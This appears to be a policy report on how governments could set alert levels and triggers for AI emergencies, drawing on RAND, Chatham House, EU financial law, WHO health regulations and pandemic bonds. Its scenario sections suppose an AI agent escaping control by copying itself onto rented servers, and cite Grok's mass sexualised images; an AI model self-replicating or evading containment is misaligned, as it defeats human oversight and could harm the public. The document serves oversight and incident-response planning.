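| Somani and colleagues, for RAND | Signs that humans are losing control of an AI system, under a definition governments have yet to agree | Developers follow escalation plans they have practised, and contain the system | Mostly developers, in coordination with governments and AI safety institutes | A law requiring developers to report risks and incidents. Containment relies on the developer |
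| Chatham House, red lines | Someone crosses a limit that states or institutions agreed in advance | An institution starts a prepared protocol, such as reporting threats from AI-designed biological weapons | Bodies such as the UN's disarmament office, and companies that have agreed to shut down or patch models | The institution's existing mandate, without a new comprehensive treaty |
| Chatham House, contingency powers | Conditions set out in national rules | Officials demand data, restrict a system or contact other countries | National governments | New or updated emergency law, with judicial limits |
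| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Tests show a model nearing a "yellow line" or crossing a "red line" | The developer adds safeguards and oversight, or restricts further development or release | Developers | None, because the framework is voluntary |

Somani and colleagues point out that thresholds are missing but don't propose any. They want governments and developers to agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and developers to rehearse their escalation plans. Those steps would help staff on duty at a company know whom to call, but a minister would still have no rule for when to get involved.

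Chatham House's red lines could provide one, but somebody has to define them. Chatham House mainly argues that officials should have a text ready because they have no time to negotiate from scratch in a crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had led the drafting years earlier, and governments adopted it fairly quickly once the politics allowed. The example shows the value of a finished draft, but the draft lay unused until governments wanted it. Chatham House accepts that the use of such texts depends on political will at the time.

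The Shanghai framework, which Zhang and colleagues describe, most resembles a set of alert levels because it has two thresholds and a different response at each. However, the thresholds are based on what a model can do in tests, so a model can cross one before anything has gone wrong.

### When should a test result raise the alert?

Several large developers have policies with "capability thresholds", under which they promise to add specified safeguards if tests show that a model could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic has pledged to notify the US government about models that need more than its basic level of security, and Google DeepMind has pledged to share information with authorities when a model reaches a critical level.

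A government shouldn't treat every such notice as an emergency. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold. That was a sensible precaution, and an automatic government alert would have discouraged it. A capability alert might also never end, since models rarely become less capable and competitors soon catch up. The US terrorism alert for airports similarly stayed at orange for years.

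But a crossing should make officials quicker to act on other evidence. Suppose that officials see signs of an emergency and think there is a probability *p* that it is real. Acting costs *C*, and prevents a loss of *L* if the emergency is real. Acting is then worthwhile on average if:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

If suspending a misbehaving agent for a day costs $10 million and the agent could do at most $200 million of damage, officials should suspend it once the probability of that damage exceeds 5%. If tests have shown that the same agent could black out a large city and cause $5 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

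Crossing a capability threshold might reasonably raise the alert by itself if the developer has not yet installed the safeguards its own policy requires, or if it has published the model's weights or someone has stolen them. Governments could also prepare before a threshold is crossed. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached and to estimate when they will reach it.

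These obligations depend on companies setting thresholds and reporting honestly. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues count eight that did not. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder is illustrative. No government has adopted it, and its time limits are invented. It combines the end dates of the newer American system with the Chinese practice of naming who leads.

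| Level | Evidence needed | What the government must do | Who decides | How it steps down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | A credible report that an AI system has contributed to a death or escaped its limits, or a dangerous capability without the promised safeguards | Give the case to a named officer. Ask the developer to preserve its logs and reply within 24 hours. Ask other users whether they have seen the same problem | Duty officer at the AI regulator | Ends after 14 days unless the officer records a reason to renew it |
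| 2. Alert | Two or more organisations report what looks like the same fault, or the developer can't show that it has stopped the system | Form a team with the developer and the regulator for the affected industry. Warn all known users. Ask them to switch the system off, or record why not | Head of the regulator, or a deputy on call | Drops to level 1 after 7 days unless the head renews it in writing |
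| 3. Emergency | Severe harm has happened or is likely within days, and the level 2 team can't contain it | Open the national operations room. Order a suspension if a request has failed and the law allows it. Tell the public what to do | A minister, or a named senior official if the minister can't be reached within 30 minutes | Drops to level 2 when engineers from outside the company confirm containment. The minister reviews it every 72 hours |
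| 4. National crisis | Severe harm is spreading across several industries or countries, or nobody can stop the system | Hold daily meetings of senior ministers. Use emergency powers where necessary. Contact other affected governments | Head of government | Drops to level 3 when ministers no longer need the extra powers. The cabinet reviews it weekly |

Levels 1 and 2 rely on requests, so a regulator could adopt them without new powers over companies. Level 3 involves orders, which need legal authority, such as European product safety authorities' power to withdraw dangerous products. American federal officials would probably need a law like the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Level 4 depends on a country's emergency laws, which often limit how long a declaration can last.

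### A fault that spreads over weeks

In the hospital example, the analyst took two weeks to raise the grade. Suppose the report of the patient's death reaches the regulator on 4 March. The duty officer declares a watch that day and has to ask the other 139 hospitals whether they have noticed anything similar. If one of them finds a misranked patient on 6 March, the case moves to level 2 and the regulator asks all 140 hospitals to switch the model off, 12 days before the analyst raised the grade.

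The gain comes from the obligation to ask, and it would disappear if the hospitals answered carelessly.

A slower fault could keep recurring without reaching level 2. If one hospital reported a problem each month and every watch ended after 14 days, no two reports would be open at the same time, and the case could return to level 1 twelve times in a year. To catch this pattern, the regulator would have to keep counting reports after the watch ended. How long it should count them, and how many should trigger level 2, are separate questions.

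### A fault that spreads within hours

Now suppose that an agent starts copying itself onto rented servers at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and that the number of copies doubles every half hour. After *t* hours there are:

*N* = 2²ᵗ copies.

The number of copies grows from 16 at 4 a.m. to 4,096 at 8 a.m., so a duty officer who declared a watch and gave the developer 24 hours to reply would be far too late.

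Officials must therefore be free to start at any level their evidence supports. If a cloud company phones at 3 a.m. and the developer admits it can't stop the agent, the case starts at level 2. The deputy on call can ask cloud companies to shut down the affected servers while somebody tries to reach the minister. If the minister doesn't answer, the named official can declare level 3 at 3:30 a.m., when there are eight copies of the agent.

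This timetable is optimistic because it assumes that someone notices the incident within an hour. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The alert ladder can speed up government orders only after someone has reported the incident.

### Levels that stick, warnings people ignore and actions that don't fit

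Experience with the colours suggests that officials will find it easier to raise an AI alert than to lower it. End dates help because officials must then decide to keep an alert in place. They are riskier if an agent has escaped, since a copy might sit unused on a forgotten server for a month. Levels 3 and 4 of the ladder therefore require evidence before the alert can be lowered, and only levels 1 and 2 lapse by default. A level 3 alert could last a long time if nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, but with regular reviews a minister would at least have to explain the delay.

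To keep the public listening, a government could announce only the alerts that people can act on. Britain followed this rule for terrorism when Shapiro and Cohen wrote, and shared its other threat levels only with agencies and important companies. On the illustrative ladder, a watch would usually stay private, and a level 2 warning would go directly to the hospitals or firms that use the system. The 2009 task force also recommended telling the public afterwards what had happened to each threat. This matters for AI because a suspension that works leaves little to see, so people who aren't told what happened may conclude that the danger was never real.

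Fixed actions are harder to defend, because the next AI emergency may not resemble the one the planners had in mind. Switching off a hospital model is right if the model is misranking patients, but could do harm if the fault is in the software that records their temperatures. Chatham House wants prepared responses to be modular, so that officials can choose the parts that suit the crisis. The ladder therefore fixes the procedure more firmly than the remedy. Officials must preserve the logs, call the right people and either request a suspension or write down why they haven't. Some of their reasons will be weak, but they will have had to consider a suspension, and a reviewer can check their reasoning later.

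## When do many small harms from one model amount to a crisis?

A regulator that keeps counting small failures after each monitoring period ends will end up with a long list of them. Whether they amount to an emergency depends first on whether they have the same cause.

### Why a shared cause matters

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use different software to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Each program fails on one day in 100, independently of the others. On average, ten hospitals have a failure each day, and the number is almost always between 3 and 20, so ambulances can take patients to a nearby hospital.

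Suppose instead that all 1,000 hospitals run one model with the same failure rate. Typically, nothing fails for 99 days, and on the hundredth the software fails at every hospital at once. The average is still ten failures a day, but when the software fails, no neighboring hospital has a working system.

The spread around the average captures the difference. If *n* hospitals each fail with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two hospitals' failures, then:

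standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

The standard deviation is about 3 hospitals if their software is independent (ρ = 0) and about 99 if they all share one model (ρ = 1). Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between hospitals raises it from 3 to 22. A regulator who knows only the average failure rate therefore knows little about the risk of an emergency, and also needs to know how many hospitals depend on the same model.

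The outage of 19 July 2024 was an example of a shared failure. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Many of the machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

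After the outage, British officials met in COBR, the government's crisis committee, and Australia convened its National Coordination Mechanism, which brings together agencies and industry in emergencies. American, British and Australian officials stressed that the outage wasn't a cyberattack. Neither the United States nor Britain appears to have published a severity level for it.

The wording of the American scale would have supported a rating of at least level 3 (orange), because the harm to the economy was already demonstrable. PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident also covers threats to availability without requiring an attacker. Most individual victims would have rated their own event much lower, since they could see only that some computers wouldn't start.

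A shared fault in an AI model could be easier to fix than one that crashes computers, because many models run on the developer's servers and the developer can restore the previous version for everyone at once. But it could also be harder to notice than a crash. A model that ranks a few patients too low may run for weeks before somebody compares cases.

### How EU financial law adds incidents together

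DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has a working rule for adding up small incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) first defines a single "major" incident, which a financial firm must report. The incident must affect critical services and meet at least two of these six thresholds:

| Criterion | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
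| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the relevant financial counterparts; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or a client or counterpart that matters especially to the business or the market |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that materially affects the business |
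| Duration | More than 24 hours in total, or more than 2 hours of downtime in systems that support critical functions |
| Geography | An impact in at least two member states |
| Data | A loss or corruption of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to comply with regulation |
| Cost | Actual or likely losses above €100,000 |

If a malicious intruder gets into the firm's systems and could cause data losses, the incident is major without a second threshold.

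Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and collectively meet the test for a major incident. Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the smallest firms and certain others are exempt. The European Union designed its reporting template to cover recurring incidents.

Suppose that a bank's payment system goes down for 90 minutes in January and again in March because of the same software fault, and that each outage costs €60,000. Neither outage reaches a threshold. Together they come to three hours and €120,000, which is over two thresholds, so the bank must report them as one major incident. (This assumes that the bank adds up the downtime, which is the natural reading of "collectively".)

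The word "apparent" is useful because it lets a bank start counting incidents before proving their cause. But each firm counts only its own incidents. If the same cloud service causes one small outage at each of 50 banks, no bank has had two, so the rule isn't triggered. The Commission's stated reason for the rule is that recurring incidents can reveal weak risk management inside a firm, which is a different problem from a fault that affects a whole industry.

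Financial authorities could still notice such a fault from the major incidents that firms do report. When an incident matters to another member state, authorities must pass on its details without anonymising them. Neither the DORA thresholds nor the aggregation rule activates a crisis plan, so here too firms report the small harms and officials decide what to do next.

### A clustering rule for AI

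The eight-step test for international escalation includes a similar rule. An analyst can match an incident to earlier ones, including near misses, within a rolling window whose length depends on the root cause (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*).

| Root cause | What the incidents have in common | Window | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
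| Technical | The same model, training data or other component | About 30 days | One update misranks patients at twelve hospitals |
| Contextual | The same kind of use or group of users | About 60 days | Teenagers become dependent on companion chatbots from three companies |
| Capability | The same behaviour in different models | About 90 days | Several companies' models agree with users' delusions |

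The windows are longer when the reports come from unconnected companies, because such patterns take longer to surface. Gomez and colleagues cite DORA as a precedent, but they say its rule groups incidents that share a root cause *or* fall within six months. The regulation requires both, so the precedent is narrower than they suggest.

The 30-day window would be unreliable for a fault that causes one hospital a month to file a report. Reports on 1 March and 1 April are 31 days apart, so they would fall just outside it, but DORA's six-month window would link them. A long window seems safer for technical causes, since a shared component is strong evidence that two incidents are connected, however far apart in time they are.

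### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Gomez and colleagues say Grok made about 6,700 such images an hour "at peak". They use the case to show how events that are minor individually can become severe together.

The figure of 6,700 images an hour comes from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). It is an average over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, when Oh counted the images posted by Grok's account that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". The other five leading websites for such content averaged 79 new images an hour in the same period.

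The real peak was probably higher. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, or more than 10,000 an hour. This estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group examined a sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI, classed 65% as sexualised, and applied that share to all 4.6 million images Grok had made. It found that 101 of the sampled images probably showed children, which implies about 23,000 in total, or between 19,000 and 28,000 allowing only for sampling error.

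Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. These counts use different definitions, and a sexualised image isn't always one that undresses a real person without consent. But the exact number hardly matters for deciding whether to act. By Oh's figures, Grok was producing about 85 times as many images an hour as the other leading sites averaged, so almost any rule based on an abnormal rate would have triggered that day.

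X first restricted the feature on 8 January, eight days after the flood began, according to The Decoder. It restricted it further the following week, after authorities in several countries had intervened. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok was still operating in the United States with limited government intervention. A lack of data doesn't explain the delay, because the images were public and outsiders could count them.

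### ChatGPT and possible signs of psychosis

The other case has no comparable starting date. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these groups overlap. Gomez and colleagues give 0.07% as the figure for psychosis, mania and suicidal ideation combined, which is too low because it leaves out the larger suicide-related group.

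The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies the 0.07% to about 800 million weekly users, which gives 560,000 people. This doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because some would have been ill anyway and some may have benefited from the conversation. OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false positives. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000.

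Gomez and colleagues say the Grok images escalated despite scoring below level 4 because of their combined severity and their spread across borders. They also use cross-border spread to explain why the psychological harm escalated. The evidence of spread was stronger for Grok, which regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations into. The lawsuits and medical reports about chatbots came mainly from the United States, and the team inferred harm elsewhere from the models' worldwide use.

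### When the harm never stops

Gomez and colleagues call psychological harm from chatbots a standing condition, a continuing harm spread over a large population, with no single event that marks its start. If the existence of harm were enough to meet a threshold, it would be met every day. Officials would then face a permanent emergency or learn to ignore it.

The proposed remedy comes from finance. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud every month, and they escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how often a harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects. Gomez and colleagues call this tolerance-based monitoring, and they propose agreeing on categories of harm, measuring them continuously and then choosing the tolerances.

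The first step is already difficult because companies measure different harms. OpenAI measures possible signs of psychosis, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment", which includes a distorted view of reality. In 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude, Anthropic found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and milder forms in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's to tell which company's users are worse off.

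A trigger based on change can also miss slow growth. If a harm grows by 2% a week and officials compare each week only with the last, they will never see a jump, even though the harm doubles in 35 weeks. They should therefore also compare current figures with a fixed starting point and set a fixed upper limit. They need to track the number of people affected as well as the rate, because if the rate stays at 0.07% while the number of users doubles, the number of people affected doubles too.

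### Is 140 reports a week abnormal?

Suppose that a regulator normally receives 100 reports a week about one chatbot, and then receives 140. If people report independently and at a steady average rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The excess is then:

(140 − 100) / √100 = 4 standard deviations.

For one combination of product and harm, chance alone would produce 140 or more reports in about one week in 11,000, or once in two centuries. A regulator who tracks 1,000 combinations should therefore expect such a false alarm about every 11 weeks, even though each one looks like strong evidence of a change.

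The larger problem is that the count depends on how many people report as well as how many are harmed. Suppose that 2,000 users have a harmful experience each week and 5% of them tell the regulator, producing the usual 100 reports. If a newspaper story about the chatbot links to the complaint form and the share rises to 7%, the regulator receives 140 reports, though the chatbot is no more harmful than before. If instead the number of users harmed rises by 40% while people tire of complaining and the share falls to about 3.6%, the count stays at 100.

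Reports also tend to arrive in bunches, for instance when a support group encourages its members to complain. If the standard deviation of past counts is 20, twice what the Poisson model predicts, the same week is only two standard deviations above normal.

Officials can check for these effects before escalating. If complaints about rival chatbots also rose by 40%, publicity is a likely explanation. The latest update may be the cause if complaints rose only among users who had received it. A developer could also review a random sample of conversations each week, which wouldn't depend on users choosing to complain.

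### Finding a pattern in individual reports

Many reporting systems never run such checks. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that many have no deliberate step for combining reports and seem to have had little effect beyond the individual complaints.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a method for that step. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. If the first share is at least β times the second, and the group reports at most *b* times as readily as average for a given amount of harm, then:

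the group's risk relative to the average ≥ β/*b*.

Suppose that 140 of 1,000 hospitals use a particular model and file 60% of all reports of missed sepsis. If each hospital treats a similar number of patients, β, the group's share of reports divided by its share of patients, is 0.60/0.14, or about 4.3. Even if publicity has made these hospitals twice as likely to report a missed case, their patients face at least 2.1 times the average risk. The regulator doesn't need to know the true reporting rate, only a limit on how much it differs between groups.

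The method updates its evidence with each new report. In one version, an imaginary gambler repeatedly bets that the next report will come from a given group. The gambler shouldn't expect to profit unless the group is over-represented, so large winnings are evidence that it is. The method flags the group once the winnings pass a limit that rises with the number of groups under test, so officials can check after every report without multiplying false alarms.

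Dai and colleagues tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, and allowed at most a 10% chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. With β set to 2, the gambling method flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Two other versions flagged the same group on 22 February and 28 March, though the earlier one had a weaker statistical guarantee. Boys aged 12 to 17 were flagged in May, around the time regulators authorised the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds.

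This is encouraging, since a few dozen reports were enough. But the test was retrospective, and the team already knew to look for myocarditis. The team also had reasonable estimates of how many people in each group had been vaccinated. A regulator would need similar figures for AI users, which developers often hold. The method also only finds harm that falls unevenly, because if a chatbot harms every group equally, no group is over-represented in the reports.

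### Three objections to adding harms together

"Same behaviour in different models" could describe almost any chatbot error. An official who wanted an emergency could group every false answer from the past 90 days under "hallucination", the usual term for a model's invented facts, while a company could insist that each failure had its own cause. PPD-41's wording about groups of related incidents is open to the same dispute. A sensible limit would be to declare an emergency over a cluster only when one coordinated action, such as withdrawing an update or disabling a feature, would stop most of the harm. Grok's images would meet that condition. Agreeable chatbots from five companies probably wouldn't, though officials should still study them together.

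The objection that nobody holds the data is harder to answer. Gomez and colleagues accept that a single developer can reliably match only technical causes, and that the wider patterns require a central body with reports from several companies. Public incident databases can't replace such a body because they depend heavily on English-language news. As a modest start, developers could send a regulator weekly counts in agreed categories, without the text of any conversation. Each company would still have some reason to define the categories narrowly, so an auditor would need to check a sample.

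Emergency powers may also be the wrong tool for a chronic harm. If chatbots worsen some users' delusions at a steady rate, the useful measures are probably design standards, independent testing and liability for companies that ignore the problem. These take months to write and should last for years, while emergency powers are meant to be brief. The case for emergency action is stronger when the rate jumps after a new model is released and restoring the old one would quickly reduce the harm.

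But calling a harm "chronic" shouldn't make it acceptable. Without agreed tolerances, developers choose their own baselines, and a company whose product was harmful from the start would have a high baseline and no increase to explain. A regulator should therefore justify the baseline before using it to decide what counts as abnormal.

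## Should the trigger be automatic or left to judgment?

A regulator with a well-chosen baseline still has to decide what happens when a count rises far above it. A rule could activate the response plan at once, or an official could review the evidence before deciding. Public health has tried both, and its experience favours a mixture. In either case, it helps to work out first how strong the evidence needs to be.

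### How likely must an emergency be?

Suppose officials think there is a probability *p* that an emergency is real. Acting on a false alarm costs *F*, and failing to act on a real emergency costs *M*, each compared with making the right choice. On average, acting then costs (1 − *p*)*F* and doing nothing costs *pM*. Acting is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or:

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The earlier rule for suspending an agent, *p* > *C*/*L*, is the same rule with the losses counted differently. There, suspending the agent causes a loss of *C* whether or not the danger is real, so *F* = *C* and *M* = *L* − *C*.

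Even a good detector may leave officials far from certain. Suppose a real emergency begins in one week in 1,000, or about once in 19 years. A detector catches 90% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other weeks. When it goes off, the probability that the emergency is real is:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083, or about 8%.

Eleven in twelve alarms are false, so the chance that an alarm is real is about 8%. Acting is still right, because that is four times the threshold for acting, and officials would face a false alarm only about once every two years.

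The answer depends heavily on how common real emergencies are, which nobody knows for AI. With the same detector and the same costs, acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if real emergencies begin at least once every 86 years or so. Two officials who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about whether to act on an alarm because one expects an AI emergency every decade and the other expects one every few centuries.

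### Trust, delay and partial responses

The calculation assumes that people do what the government asks. The police in Phoenix, who reacted strongly only to the first orange terrorism alert, are a reminder that they may not. If only a share *e* of users follow a request to switch a model off, acting prevents only *eM* of the loss, and the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *eM*). With one user in five complying, it rises to about 9%, and the alarm in the example is no longer worth acting on. (This assumes that a false alarm costs as much as before. If its cost falls mainly on the users who comply, the threshold moves much less.)

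Waiting for evidence can also be better than acting immediately or doing nothing. Suppose officials can order a second check, as accurate as the first and independent of it. If it also finds a problem, the probability of an emergency rises from 8% to 89%. If it finds none, the probability falls to 0.9%, which is below the threshold. With *F* at $10 million and *M* at $500 million, waiting for the check beats acting immediately as long as the delay adds less than about $67 million to the damage. A regulator could probably wait an hour to check a hospital model, but perhaps not to check an agent that doubles its copies every half hour. These figures also require the two checks to be independent, which they would not be if two analysts read the same faulty log.

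Officials can also take intermediate steps. If a one-day meeting of the right people costs $20,000 and failing to hold it could cost the same $500 million, the meeting is worthwhile even if the probability of that loss is only one in 25,000. A shutdown that costs $10 million needs much stronger evidence. With a single trigger for both, officials would either hold the meeting too late or order the shutdown too early.

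### Rules and discretion in global health

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement under which countries report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). They allow almost no discretion at the first step and a great deal at the last.

| Step | Rule | Room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Notify without further questions | A single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS | Very little, once doctors have identified the disease |
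| Notify after a four-question test | At least two answers are yes. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | A good deal |
| Declare a global emergency | The event is extraordinary, threatens other countries through the spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response | Wide, and the decision belongs to WHO's Director-General |

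Under the first rule, a country must report a case "irrespective of the context in which it occurs", according to a WHO briefing. Officials can't argue that one case of smallpox is too small to matter. For other diseases, including cholera and Ebola, they must always apply the four-question test but don't always have to notify WHO.

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested how well national offices apply these rules. They sent ten invented events to the offices in 2009, and 142 countries replied. The median office recognised four of the five events that an expert panel considered notifiable, but correctly ruled out only two of the four that the panel considered not notifiable. The offices agreed well on obvious cases and poorly on others, particularly about the risk of international spread.

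About two-thirds of the offices broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once. Following it strictly would have made their results worse, because the median office would have passed over only one of the four harmless events and would not have caught significantly more real ones. The trouble was probably in how the offices answered the four questions, since the seven experts followed the rule every time it applied. The result is therefore weaker evidence for judgment than it seems, because a mechanical rule can't be more reliable than the judgments that go into it.

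The test also left out the politics, since an official who answers a survey doesn't risk a ban on the country's exports. In the survey the offices reported too much, yet a WHO audit that Haustein and colleagues cite found that in practice they were "not yet a major source of early information".

### From a notification to a declaration

The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations. The amendments have been in force since 19 September 2025, according to Burci's *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (2026). Countries must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and must notify WHO within 24 hours of an assessment that shows an event is notifiable. WHO must then offer to help assess the danger. If the country refuses, WHO should share what it knows with other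 countries when the risk is large enough, which it was only permitted to do before the amendments.

A report to WHO therefore obliges WHO to act, whereas a report under the American state laws on AI requires at most a review. It doesn't oblige the Director-General to declare an emergency. The Director-General first consults the affected countries, and if they don't agree within 48 hours, the matter goes to an expert Emergency Committee for advice. The affected countries may present their views to the committee but may not ask it to postpone its meeting for that purpose. These rules leave the decision to a person while making it harder for a reluctant government to stall.

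The amendments also created a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a global health emergency must come from a communicable disease and meet four conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
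- it requires rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

None of the conditions is numerical, so the new level adds another judgment rather than an automatic trigger. It also adds few duties, because nearly all the obligations in the amendments apply equally to an ordinary global emergency. Opinio Juris' *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) says the amendments expand the Director-General's powers, but the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* stresses that recommendations in an emergency remain non-binding, so a declaration can't close a border or an airport.

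An older rule in the regulations may be more useful for AI. Countries must apply the four questions to worrying events of unknown cause, so the process can start before anyone has identified the disease. The amendments keep this rule and single out clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. Covid-19, which first appeared as unexplained pneumonia, could not have been on a list of known diseases.

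A discretionary trigger can be quick. In May 2026, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Ghebreyesus, declared a global emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026) reports that the evidence at the time was eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones in a Congolese province, plus two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital. The Whistler's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* reports him saying that no Director-General had previously made such a declaration before convening the emergency committee. Both countries' health ministers had been consulted, so there was no dispute for the committee to consider.

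The early declaration did not contain the outbreak. By 17 November there had been more than 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026). Nobody can say how much worse the outbreak would have been if the declaration had come later. This strain of Ebola had no approved vaccine or treatment when the outbreak began, and fighting had forced more than 100,000 people in the area from their homes.

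### Pandemic bonds with numerical conditions

After the delayed response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014, the World Bank tried to take discretion out of emergency funding. In 2017 it sold "pandemic bonds" to investors and signed similar contracts with insurers. Investors received high interest, and if an outbreak met certain conditions, some or all of their money would go to fighting it in poor countries. Together, the bonds and contracts could pay up to $425 million.

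The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in the countries eligible for World Bank lending
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- an exponential growth rate in the number of cases.

An outside firm did the calculations, so neither a donor nor a health minister could block a payment.

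Covid-19 met the last condition, on growth, in the week beginning 31 March 2020. The firm needed the following week's data to confirm this and reported in mid-April, 11 weeks after WHO's Director-General declared a global emergency. The facility's board allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries on 27 April, and the last of the money arrived by the end of September.

The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the bonds paid, or 0.62% of the world total. On that measure the money came early, but countries with few tests also report few cases. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, and Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that the payout was greater than all the public money put into the facility. This was partly luck, since without a large pandemic the donors would have received nothing for their premiums.

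An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo showed the other weakness. It killed more than 2,200 people from 2018 to 2020, and the bonds paid nothing, probably because they covered outbreaks that crossed borders and this one hardly did. Congo still received money through the facility's "cash window", which a steering committee could use for outbreaks that missed the bonds' strict conditions, as Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) explains. The committee released $50 million for this outbreak and $11.4 million for a smaller one in 2018, and the money moved within days of approval.

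Some of the numerical conditions worked against the purpose of the scheme. A country with few laboratories would struggle to confirm 20% of its cases, however many people were dying. A country that slowed an outbreak could lose its payment by failing the growth condition. The bonds' designers had also hoped that insurance would encourage governments to report outbreaks early, an idea that Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time* traces to a panel WHO commissioned after the West African epidemic. But a payment that required 250 deaths did little to reward early reporting.

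The conditions were strict for a commercial reason. Investors lose money on a false alarm and lose nothing directly if the bonds fail to pay in a real emergency, so they charge more for looser conditions. Insurance Journal reports a premium of 11.5% for the class of bonds with the looser triggers. In the formula's terms, the price depended on *F* and very little on *M*. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020. An opinion article in Devex called for improving the scheme instead of discarding it, because asking donors for money after a crisis starts also causes delays.

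### When does a rule do better than a person?

An automatic trigger can act faster than people can meet. Chatham House proposes "circuit breakers" inside AI systems that trip when a model's output meets certain conditions, such as solving the main technical problem holding up a chemical attack. If an agent starts copying itself at night, an automatic stop may be the only one that comes in time.

An automatic rule also gives some protection from lobbying by worried ministers or large employers, but they can still pressure whoever supplies the numbers. If a plan activates when 10% of hospitals report a fault, a company might persuade one hospital to call its problem a staffing error. The World Bank's outside firm was hard to lobby, but it relied on case counts that governments collected.

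Judgment handles unanticipated events and late or poor data better than an automatic trigger does. An experienced doctor can see that a few deaths among nurses are more worrying than the same number spread across a city. Offices that used the four-question test more frequently also agreed with the experts more often, which suggests that training helps too, though frequency of use and national income together explained only 15% of the variation.

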